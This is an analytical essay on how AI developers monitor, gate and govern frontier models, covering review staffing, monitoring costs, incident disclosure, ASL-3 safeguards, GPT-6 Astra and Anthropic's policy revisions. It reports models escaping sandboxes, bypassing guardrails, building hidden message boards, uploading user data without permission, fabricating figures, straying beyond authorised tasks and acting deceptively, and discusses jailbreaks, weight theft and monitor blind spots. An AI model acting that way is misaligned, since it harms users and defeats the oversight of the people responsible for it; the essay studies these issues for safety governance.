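The number of reviewers a company needs depends mostly on the number of false alarms. As an invented example, suppose a service handles 10 million sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A detector that is cheap to run catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. A second, more expensive stage keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

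| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| After the cheap detector | 90 | About 10,000 |
| After the second stage | 81 | About 100 |

Staff then have 181 sessions to review each day. At 30 minutes each, that takes about 90 hours. If a reviewer can do six hours of this work in a shift, the company needs 15 reviewers on duty every day, or about 21 on the payroll if each has two days off a week. Without the second stage, staff would face about 10,090 alerts and 5,000 hours of work a day, and more than 99% of those alerts would be false.

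The workload doesn't fall in proportion to the number of harmful sessions. If 10 sessions a day were harmful instead of 100, the second stage would pass on about 8 true alarms and still 100 false ones, and staff would spend 54 hours a day reviewing them. Only about one alert in 13 would be real, so reviewers may come to expect every alert to be false.

The example's 1% false-positive rate for the second stage is also optimistic, because the harmless sessions that reach that stage already looked harmful to the first detector and so are harder to clear than ordinary ones. If the second stage sent 5% of them on for review instead, the daily review time would rise from 90 hours to about 290.

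A deadline makes the job harder still because alerts do not arrive evenly. Reviewing 181 alerts a day keeps almost four people busy around the clock, but if the alerts come at random, about a third of half-hours will bring more than four. To fall behind in fewer than 1% of half-hours, the company would need nine people on duty at all times, or about 38 on the payroll working 40-hour weeks. A manager looking for savings would notice that several of them had nothing to do much of the time.

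OpenAI limits this problem by applying its 30-minute rule only to top-priority alerts. The rest can wait, so OpenAI needs fewer staff, provided that the system ranks alerts correctly. The three teams paged must also include people who understand the job well enough to judge it, even in the middle of the night.

### The price, and who sets the budget

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers. *Inference* means running a model to produce output, which also happens during reinforcement learning and testing. The overhead varies substantially between kinds of work. Since every 100 units of compute spent running monitored models require about 20 more for monitoring, monitoring takes about a sixth of the combined total, which is less than the "fifth of the machine" that Constantin describes.

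The 20% compute figure also excludes most of what the public uses. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Register that it reflects internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The compute for monitoring ChatGPT's customers is separate and could be a different proportion.

That overhead is still high for a system that starts with detectors that use little computing power. If an investigator used as much computing power as the session it examined, and examined one session in a thousand as in the example above, it would add only 0.1%. OpenAI's investigators presumably examine far more sessions than that, or spend much longer on each. This would make sense in research, where the sessions are riskier than an average chat and one missed case can be serious.

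Human reviewers probably cost much less than the computing needed for monitoring. As an invented example, suppose a company spends $500 million a year on the inference it monitors. The computing for monitoring would add $100 million, while 38 reviewers at $300,000 each would cost about $11 million. These figures suggest that a company already paying for detectors would save little by understaffing the team that reviews what they flag. Recruiting enough people with the right skills may be harder than paying them.

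Safeguards can also delay work. In August, a significant number of OpenAI's training and test jobs were still waiting to move to the new, more secure environments. Mia Glaese, the company's head of safety and alignment research, said it was "very far from everything running back to normal", Forkast reported.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The people who make the final decision therefore also control spending. If the advisory group recommends better monitoring, leadership must both accept the advice and fund it, and funding is easier to delay without an explicit refusal.

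A fixed rule gives leaders less room to leave monitoring short of resources. OpenAI requires monitoring for whole classes of work, so a team that wants to train a model must also find the computing power for monitoring. If that computing power came from a separate safety budget, research could double while monitoring resources stayed the same. But a team that must draw on its own allowance has a reason to seek exemptions, so someone outside the team should decide on them.

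OpenAI's August announcement gives the computing overhead but not the number of staff, so it doesn't show whether enough people are on call. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. That documentation could state who will answer the alerts, and a run without enough reviewers would have to wait.

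### Tens of thousands of incidents

Companies that monitor more closely also find more incidents to investigate. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* for Axios on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents from recent months. The figure, which comes from unnamed sources, covers cases in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing guardrails, creating message boards, escaping from isolated environments or hijacking websites.

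The count of tens of thousands includes incidents in the real world and in internal tests, including tests in which the companies were trying to make a model misbehave. It also includes failed attempts, and most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. The figure is therefore not a count of break-ins, and it doesn't measure how often an ordinary customer meets a misbehaving model. The sources said the total could grow well beyond tens of thousands.

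A large total is partly due to the amount of testing the companies do, which Mills notes is hundreds of thousands of runs or more. In one set of tests, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its isolated environment in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. But Anthropic designed those tests so that the model could complete the task only by escaping, and the rate in ordinary work should be much lower.

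Even a harmless incident takes time to check. At half an hour each, 30,000 incidents would take 15,000 hours, about a year's work for eight people. Serious ones, such as the Hugging Face attack, take far longer. Sam Altman said that the company's review of its agents' behaviour had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

Ten days before the Axios report, OpenAI introduced a procedure for deciding which cases to make public. Fried and Sabin (2026) explain in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee may flag a suspected case for review by safety and alignment teams. OpenAI promises to report cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which often involve other organisations, take longer. Security and legal obligations can delay any of these reports. 日本時事新聞 reports that when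 staff disagree about whether to publish a case, the Safety Advisory Group decides, and employees who disagree with its decision can take the matter to senior leadership.

OpenAI published accounts of six incidents at the same time. In one, a model searched public code for passwords other people had exposed by mistake, and later invented earnings figures when it could not find the real ones. In others, models uploaded users' data or images to public file-hosting sites without asking.

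The dates suggest that OpenAI found some of these incidents late. The earliest happened in October 2025, according to Fried and Sabin. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, dated 16 September 2026, describes all six as behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months. If both are right, at least four months passed between the October incident and its discovery. A promise to publish within 12 business days does not shorten that delay, because the 12 days start only after someone has noticed the problem.

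### Anthropic's plan to log everything

OpenAI's system is mainly designed to catch a model misbehaving in time to stop it. Anthropic has a broader goal of keeping a central record of all critical work on AI development, whether done by people or models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its safety framework, calls this an "eyes on everything" state. AI would search the record for security threats, worrying behaviour by insiders, and training that conflicts with the public document describing how Anthropic's models should behave.

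The policy lists this among the company's plans for AI that could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. By then, people would do little of the work themselves and might not notice if something went wrong. A central record would also help after an incident. With one set of logs to search, the OpenAI leaders who dealt with the July outage might have found the agents' message board.

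The entry in Anthropic's policy gives no date for reaching this goal and no figure for how much of the work it already logs. Anthropic promises instead to publish the plan's status and any noteworthy findings in its Risk Reports, with a review by at least one disinterested outsider. The escape rate for Opus 5.5 comes from tests, so it isn't evidence of progress on logging. A useful progress report would state what share of training runs, code changes and data changes the logs contain, and how much of that material AI systems analyse. It would need both figures because collecting logs is easier than analysing them, and a company could log everything while hardly looking at the logs.

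### Privacy, and customers whose data is not kept

Comprehensive logging means watching employees closely. Anthropic's policy recommends that the industry adopt internal controls or monitoring strong enough to constrain even a company's chief executive. This makes sense for a system with which one insider could do great damage. But in a log, an employee gathering documents about a safety problem to show a regulator may look much like one stealing secrets. If the managers whom that employee wants to report can search the logs, monitoring will discourage some of the warnings that companies need. It would be safer to give this access to a team that does not answer to those managers.

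The staged design limits how many customer conversations staff read. In the worked example, software examines all 10 million sessions each day, and staff open 181. About 100 of those are harmless, so staff still read some 36,500 harmless conversations a year. Reducing false alarms therefore protects customers' privacy as well as saving staff time.

Too little monitoring can also harm privacy. Mills reports that OpenAI agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online. A monitor that catches an agent uploading a file can prevent such a leak, but it has to process the same private material.

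The hardest customers to monitor are businesses, often ones that handle medical, legal or financial records, whose contracts prevent the developer from storing their requests or the model's answers. A detector that runs while the model is writing can still block a dangerous answer in these sessions. But human reviewers cannot read the sessions afterwards, and the developer cannot search them when a new kind of misuse is discovered.

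日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI sees the ability to combine information from several accounts as an advantage of investigating after the fact. This requires stored records. A fraudster who spreads a scam over 50 short sessions may do nothing in any one of them that a live detector would block, and without records investigators can't connect the sessions. Customers could keep their own logs and investigate alerts themselves, but a small company may have nobody to do that, and a dishonest customer would not want to.

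A developer could also write an exception into the contract that lets it keep only the sessions its monitors flag. In the worked example, keeping every session the cheap detector flags would mean storing about 10,000 a day, nearly all of them harmless. Keeping only those the second stage also flags would reduce that to 181, but the developer would have no record of the 19 harmful sessions its monitors missed.

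## Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra: applying safeguards before the risk is certain

Monitors find harm that is under way or has already happened. That may be too late for a biological weapon or an attack on a hospital network, so developers promise in their safety frameworks to act on what a model could do before anyone misuses it. Tests often fail to establish what a model could do, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both tightened their safeguards before they were sure. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone make a weapon. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model could break into well-defended computer systems by itself.

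### The evidence on biological weapons

Anthropic's safety framework groups safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Before Opus 4, the company had released every model under ASL-2. That level includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also includes defences against opportunistic theft of the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. ASL-3 safeguards are meant to withstand more capable attackers, though not governments.

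Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while another could also use the model with its safeguards removed. The first group's plans scored 25% on average and the second group's 63%, about 2.5 times as high. The difference is large, but the trial was small, and someone with a good written plan would still have much to do before they had a working weapon.

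The main worry was that the model could help people without expertise. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* describes a TIME article that said safety evaluators had found the model may be able to help novices build bioweapons. Giving this help to novices matters more than giving it to experts, because there are far more novices and they have fewer other ways to learn.

Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. Its policy at the time required the stricter ASL-3 safeguards anyway, because they applied if a model had reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below one.

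### What the ASL-3 protections consisted of

Anthropic put the protections in place when it released the model on 22 May 2025. Some of them limit what users can get out of it. *Classifiers*, separate models trained to recognise dangerous exchanges, block those exchanges in real time. More powerful classifiers search stored conversations for signs of a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Anthropic exempts some users from the blocking, because a vaccine researcher, for example, may have good reason to ask about a dangerous virus.

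Anthropic is most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject. Making a weapon takes many steps, so a jailbreak that extracts one answer is much less useful than one that extracts nearly all of them.

The other protections guard the model's weights, which a thief could use to run the model without any classifiers. Anthropic limited outbound traffic from its systems, as Crouse (2025) explains in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. This slows a theft because the weights of a large model are an enormous file. If the weights filled one terabyte, a thief who could send out a gigabyte per second would need about 17 minutes. At 10 megabytes per second, the theft would take more than a day, and security staff would have time to notice.

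Anthropic could apply these safeguards at launch because it had started work on them early. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require ASL-3, but that Anthropic began implementing the standard because it expected that a later model might. Once the safeguards existed, applying them probably made the release faster than running more tests until the company could show that Opus 4 was safe enough for ASL-2. Those tests might have taken months and could have failed to show it.

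### What the classifiers cost

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) described Anthropic's first published version of these classifiers a few months before Claude Opus 4 launched. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) described a successor that uses much less compute.

| Version | Extra computing power | Effect on ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 23.7% | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points |
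| January 2026 | About 1% | 0.05% of requests refused |

The first version cut the success rate of a set of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The second version saves computing power by checking in stages, as OpenAI's monitoring does.

Almost everyone who uses a chatbot means no harm, so nearly all these refusals are mistakes. On a service handling 10 million requests a day, the first version would wrongly refuse about 38,000 of them and the second about 5,000. A microbiologist might get several of these refusals in a week, while someone asking for a recipe will probably never get one.

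According to the January 2025 figures, the classifiers made every answer nearly a quarter more expensive to produce, and nobody had confirmed the danger they guarded against. A year later, the same kind of protection added almost nothing to the cost. Anthropic had a reason to make the classifiers cheaper because it was already paying for them. A company that waits for proof of danger may never do that work, and will then judge safeguards by the cost of the first version.

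### How OpenAI assessed Astra

OpenAI's decision took longer and disrupted more of its work. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help
- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal

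A flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about is called a *zero-day*, because they have had no days to fix it.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced or did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical level, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Said a significant number of Astra's training and test jobs were still paused |
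| 28 August | Restarted the large training run it had held back |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical, the first model at that level, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |

OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached its first conclusion only the night before. It promised to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model, and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent.

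By September OpenAI had more evidence, which it set out in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can mean that the model saw the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol with much less computation. It also found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test.

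Experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It built an attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a web file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

This is impressive, but it does not clearly meet the definition. One browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems, and OpenAI did not mention power stations or banks in its announcement. A company that wanted to avoid the designation could have argued over the word "many". The framework allows "holistic judgment" on such questions, and OpenAI used it to err on the side of caution, even though the designation brought delays and bad publicity.

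### Release under conditions

OpenAI planned for the possibility that someone would misuse Astra or that Astra would attack something without being told to. It has since released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more firmly. In tests with jailbreaks for hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried eight times would still have a roughly even chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also has other safeguards, which matter most against attackers who keep trying: classifiers, stricter limits for accounts it considers risky, and monitors that look across a risky user's conversations.

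OpenAI tested whether Astra would take unauthorised actions in a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack. The simulation gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its production safeguards, went for those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. However, OpenAI built the test from an incident it had studied for weeks while training Astra to stay within its authorised scope, so Astra could do worse in other situations. Zero in 100 tests would also be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

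OpenAI at first limited access to GPT-6 Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems.

OpenAI warned that its safeguards might slow, pause or stop other customers' legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. For software that uses the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported. An agent that a business leaves running overnight could therefore stop partway through and sit idle until morning.

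### Who decides under the Preparedness Framework

The OpenAI framework covers only *severe harm*, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For each model it covers, staff write one report on its capabilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group reads both. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest better ones.

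OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive names, can reject these recommendations or decide without the group. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and picks the chair. A member who often recommends delay could therefore lose the seat without anyone having to give a reason. The only formal check on the chief executive is the board's power to reverse a decision.

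One advantage of this arrangement is that one identifiable person is responsible for the outcome. OpenAI also promises to publish its test results and its reasoning for a major release, along with information about safeguards for the most capable models. But it does not promise to disclose when the group recommended something else. Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, so they may learn of a disagreement that customers and regulators never hear about. OpenAI's August and September announcements on Astra do not mention the group.

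The framework is also stricter about Critical models than OpenAI's conduct would suggest. In it, OpenAI promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and the April 2025 version gives detailed examples of safeguards only for the lower level, High. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach. On 18 August, when Astra was possibly already Critical, the company was still only promising a revision. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) took that promise as an admission that the framework was outdated.

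OpenAI had promised to halt development, but it continued some of the work. It can argue that it kept the promise in substance. On 7 August it did not yet know that Astra was Critical, and it paused the work that fell short of its new controls. It restarted the large training run only after introducing new requirements. The September announcement lists protections but gives no standard for judging them. OpenAI had written its rule for this situation 16 months in advance, but still had to work out the details in about three weeks.

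### The clause about rivals

OpenAI may also loosen its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must announce it publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

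The reasoning is that if anyone can already get the same hacking help from a careless competitor, OpenAI stops few attackers by refusing it and frustrates many honest users.

But two developers with weak safeguards pose more risk than one, because an attacker banned by one can go to the other, and a jailbreak that fails on one model may work on the other. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival is also weak if the rival has almost no protection. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 90% of attacks and the rival's stopped 10%, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 11% and still keep the promise. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

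A less conspicuous passage may matter more. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it routinely considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. Competition can therefore influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI invoking the clause or having to make a public announcement.

OpenAI did not cite the clause for Astra. It had introduced the clause in the April 2025 revision that also dropped an older limit. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", and that the changes divided safety experts, some of whom praised the clearer risk categories.

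### GPT-6.1 Astra and the staff who object

On 28 September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. These tests measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend, rather than how capable it is. According to the Wall Street Journal report that Reuters cited, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

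This is a clear improvement on how the company handled the ChatGPT update of April 2025, when it overrode the opinions of a few testers. This time it had test results and a standard to compare them with, and it gave up a planned release.

People can still disagree about a model's safety after seeing test results. A separate Axios report of 24 November described staff who doubt that some unreleased models can be released safely. Outsiders can hardly assess these doubts because they cannot examine the models, so it is important that the people who can examine them feel free to object.

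Three former employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, say this freedom has shrunk at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote to the company's safety oversight bodies a week after it dismissed them. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, and the other two had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. They say they followed the company's norms, especially when dealing with outside researchers, and that their abrupt dismissal has made colleagues afraid to speak.

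The letter gives only their side, and a company may dismiss someone for good reasons that it cannot discuss. But the effect on colleagues does not depend entirely on who is right. Employees who do not know which contacts or objections could get them dismissed will probably make fewer of both.

### Safety cases for training

On the day of the Reuters report, OpenAI published guidelines on *safety cases* that would give objections a formal place. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that releasing a system for a particular use is safe enough. A test score alone is not sufficient, because whoever writes the safety case must explain why the score and the other evidence together support that conclusion.

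OpenAI wants to apply the idea to training, before any decision about deployment. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge with each generation of models.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes what the argument has to cover. The first part is how training avoids teaching bad behaviour, for instance by finding and repairing tasks that a model can pass by cheating. Staff should also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour, which would undermine results such as Astra's zero in the simulated attack. The second part is isolation, including permanent records of what agents did. The third is monitoring, with training pausing automatically if nobody responds to a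 priority alert in time.

The review would then go as follows:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Someone else writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk.
3. The training team answers it.
4. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run.

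If staff discover something that invalidates the argument, such as a new security flaw, they must activate a plan to pause all related training. Auditors should have enough access to check the case. The senior leader responsible for a run also answers for its safety in performance reviews.

The veto differs from the Preparedness Framework, under which safety advisers can only recommend. Suppose three reviewers each have a 30% chance of spotting the problem with a dangerous run and a 5% chance of objecting to a safe one. If stopping a run takes a majority, they stop about 22% of dangerous runs and fewer than 1% of safe ones. If one objection is enough, as with a veto, they stop about 66% of dangerous runs, three times as many, but also 14% of safe ones.

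Those figures assume that the reviewers judge independently, but they work together, report to the same chief executive and read the same safety case, so they will often miss the same problem. The dissent report is valuable because it gives them a second account, written by someone whose task is to disagree. It would have helped the two employees who warned executives about monitoring before the Hugging Face attack, because the guidelines would have required the training team to answer their objection.

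OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and expected to revise them. The veto also applies to training runs. The chief executive still makes the final decision on releasing a model.

### When precaution is worth its cost

Applying ASL-3 to Opus 4 was a fairly easy choice. A weapon built with the model's help could kill very large numbers of people, Anthropic had already built the protections, and the classifiers affected a narrow subject that few customers ask about. Even if later tests had shown that the model did not pose this danger, the company would only have lost some computing power and inconvenienced some biologists. It could also have relaxed the safeguards later, but it could not have taken back weapon instructions that someone had already obtained.

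Safeguards for Astra are harder to judge, because defenders use hacking skills too. Suppose 1,000 people ask for advanced help with finding security flaws, 990 to protect their own systems and 10 to attack someone else's. A safeguard that refuses 90% of the attackers and 10% of the defenders turns away 9 attackers and 99 defenders. It does more good than harm only if the benefit of stopping one attacker outweighs the harm of turning away 11 defenders. That is probably true for an attack on a hospital, but it may not be for a nuisance attack on a small website.

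Vetted access reduces the number of defenders hindered for each attacker stopped. If a programme such as Daybreak Blue checked the identities of defenders and served 90 of the 99, the ratio would fall to one to one. The remaining nine would probably be people without an employer or a reputation to vouch for them, such as students and volunteers who maintain free software, some of which runs on millions of computers.

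Delay has a similar problem, because defenders cannot use Astra to find and repair flaws while OpenAI holds it back. This does little damage while attackers have nothing comparable, since the flaws stay hidden from both sides, but it becomes more harmful once a rival's model gives attackers the same ability. OpenAI's plan to let testers and defenders use the strongest tools first is reasonable because it gives them time to repair flaws before others can find them.

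OpenAI says its pauses also put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of a post by the company's leaders. It wants all leading developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing agreed thresholds. The proposal would suit OpenAI, which has already invested in such safeguards, but a cautious company does lose less if its rivals must stop at the same point. The post does not specify the exact threshold.

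A rule based on doubt has a further weakness as models improve. Because Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, developers can no longer use the test to show that a similar model is safely below a threshold. As more tests reach that point, developers will be unable to rule out dangerous abilities in almost any new model, and strict safeguards will become the normal condition of release. Developers will then need better evidence about the safeguards, which is harder to get than a test score. For example, OpenAI has no way to count the attackers who would have got through, although it can count how many flaws Astra finds in a week.

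## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: what was promised, changed and checked

Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework that it has since rewritten. It published the first version in September 2023 and the ninth in July 2026. The most important revision came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise that it would hold back dangerous models regardless of what its competitors did.

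### From a promise to a plan

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when Opus 4 launched, committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this promise with two lists, one of measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what other companies do and one of measures it thinks every leading developer should take. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the second list "unilaterally".

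Anthropic's recommendations for all developers differ most clearly from its own plan when it comes to AI that could automate AI research. It recommends that every developer of such AI make a strong argument that using or stealing its models will not make anyone, including teams backed by powerful governments, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for the same situation consists mostly of activities, such as running ambitious security projects, logging all critical development work and publishing reports. A company could complete all of them without being able to make that argument.

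For biological and chemical weapons the plan is firmer. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as those it gave Opus 4.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main commitment | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Company plans, separate from recommendations for the industry | Same as 3.0 |
| Safeguards for future models | Numbered safety levels | An argument that the risk is low | Same as 3.0 |
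| When Anthropic must pause | When its safeguards are inadequate | In a few cases that depend on competitors | Same, but it "would strongly consider" pausing in others |
| Threshold for automated AI research | AI does entry-level research or dramatically speeds up progress | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | AI could replace all Anthropic's researchers, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI |

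Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains what it means for progress to double. If developers use 3 times as much computing power in a normal year and their methods become 3 times as efficient, the combined gain is 9-fold. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain, so progress has doubled if a single year brings a gain of about that size.

The July revision also clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that the overall pace of progress stays level. Anthropic argues that a level pace may well continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration. The choice is defensible, but it means that AI could be doing most of a company's research without meeting the threshold.

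### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

One reason Anthropic (2026) gave for version 3.0 was that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Another reason was that governments, especially the American federal government, had moved slowly.

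The third reason was that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards the old policy would eventually require. RAND, an American research institute, reports that the level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels to be easy to meet, but said this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

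These reasons explain why the promise was hard to keep. The policy itself adds an argument that keeping it could do harm:

1. The total risk of catastrophe depends on what all developers do.
2. If one developer pauses to add safeguards and others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace.
3. The developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public.
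4. A lone pause could therefore leave the world less safe.
5. A company should therefore not promise one unconditionally.

The argument depends heavily on how much safer the pausing company is than its rivals. Suppose one developer's models add a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe and everyone else's add 3%. If that developer pauses, the world becomes safer unless the pause raises the others' risk from 3% to more than 4%. If the developer's own models add only 0.1%, the pause makes the world less safe once the others' risk rises above 3.1%. Anthropic's case is therefore strongest if its models are much safer than its competitors', which it is badly placed to judge impartially.

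### Does each step hold?

The first step is true, but it matters more for some risks than others. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can choose the model with the weakest filters, so strict filters at one company may only send them elsewhere. But when the risk is that an AI agent breaks out of its developer's own computers, that developer created the risk and can remove it by stopping, whatever anyone else does.

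Anthropic admitted that the situation in the second step "has not yet arisen". OpenAI's training pauses have since provided a partial test. It paused some of its training for two weeks and later for four, but still released GPT-6 Astra in September and a successor in November. A leading developer can evidently survive a pause of several weeks, though a year-long pause could be quite different.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It did not need anyone else's agreement to do this. But a pause in releases mainly costs revenue, and a company can keep developing more capable models and using them internally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei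 (2026), still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

The third step is weaker for short pauses. When a company stops training, researchers can still study the models it already has. Their work would lose relevance only as competitors' models became more capable than those.

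The claim about lost influence is also in tension with Anthropic's belief in a "Race to the Top", in which a responsible company pushes others to match it. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them, after which those companies nearly always become more interested in those practices. Anthropic also credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months.

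If Anthropic's example is that powerful, other companies might also have copied its costly promise to pause, and they might now copy its decision to drop that promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic could reply that competitors readily copy a cheap filter for biology questions but would not copy a halt to their main business. That is plausible, and probably the best defence of the third step.

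The earlier steps do not fully support the last one, because a company that fears pausing alone can still promise to pause under certain conditions. Anthropic retained two such promises. The first applies if it has or will soon have a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, in which case Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are as good. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard where the cost is similar, though it will not necessarily delay to do so.

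Neither promise to delay covers the most likely situation, in which several developers are close together and at least one has weak or unknown safeguards. In that situation, Anthropic decides for itself whether to continue.

### What the critics say

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic answers that it always meant the policy to be a "living document". Both points are fair, but Anthropic's right to revise the policy does little for someone who took a job because of what it promised.

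GovAI thinks that, on balance, being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow. This is persuasive if Anthropic would have broken its promise anyway, but less so if the promise would have made the company stop, as it was meant to. Nobody will find out which would have happened, because Anthropic changed the policy before reaching the levels where it expected the safeguards to become unachievable.

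On 18 November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The main charge, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), is that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its promise to pause. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, criticised the same race, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

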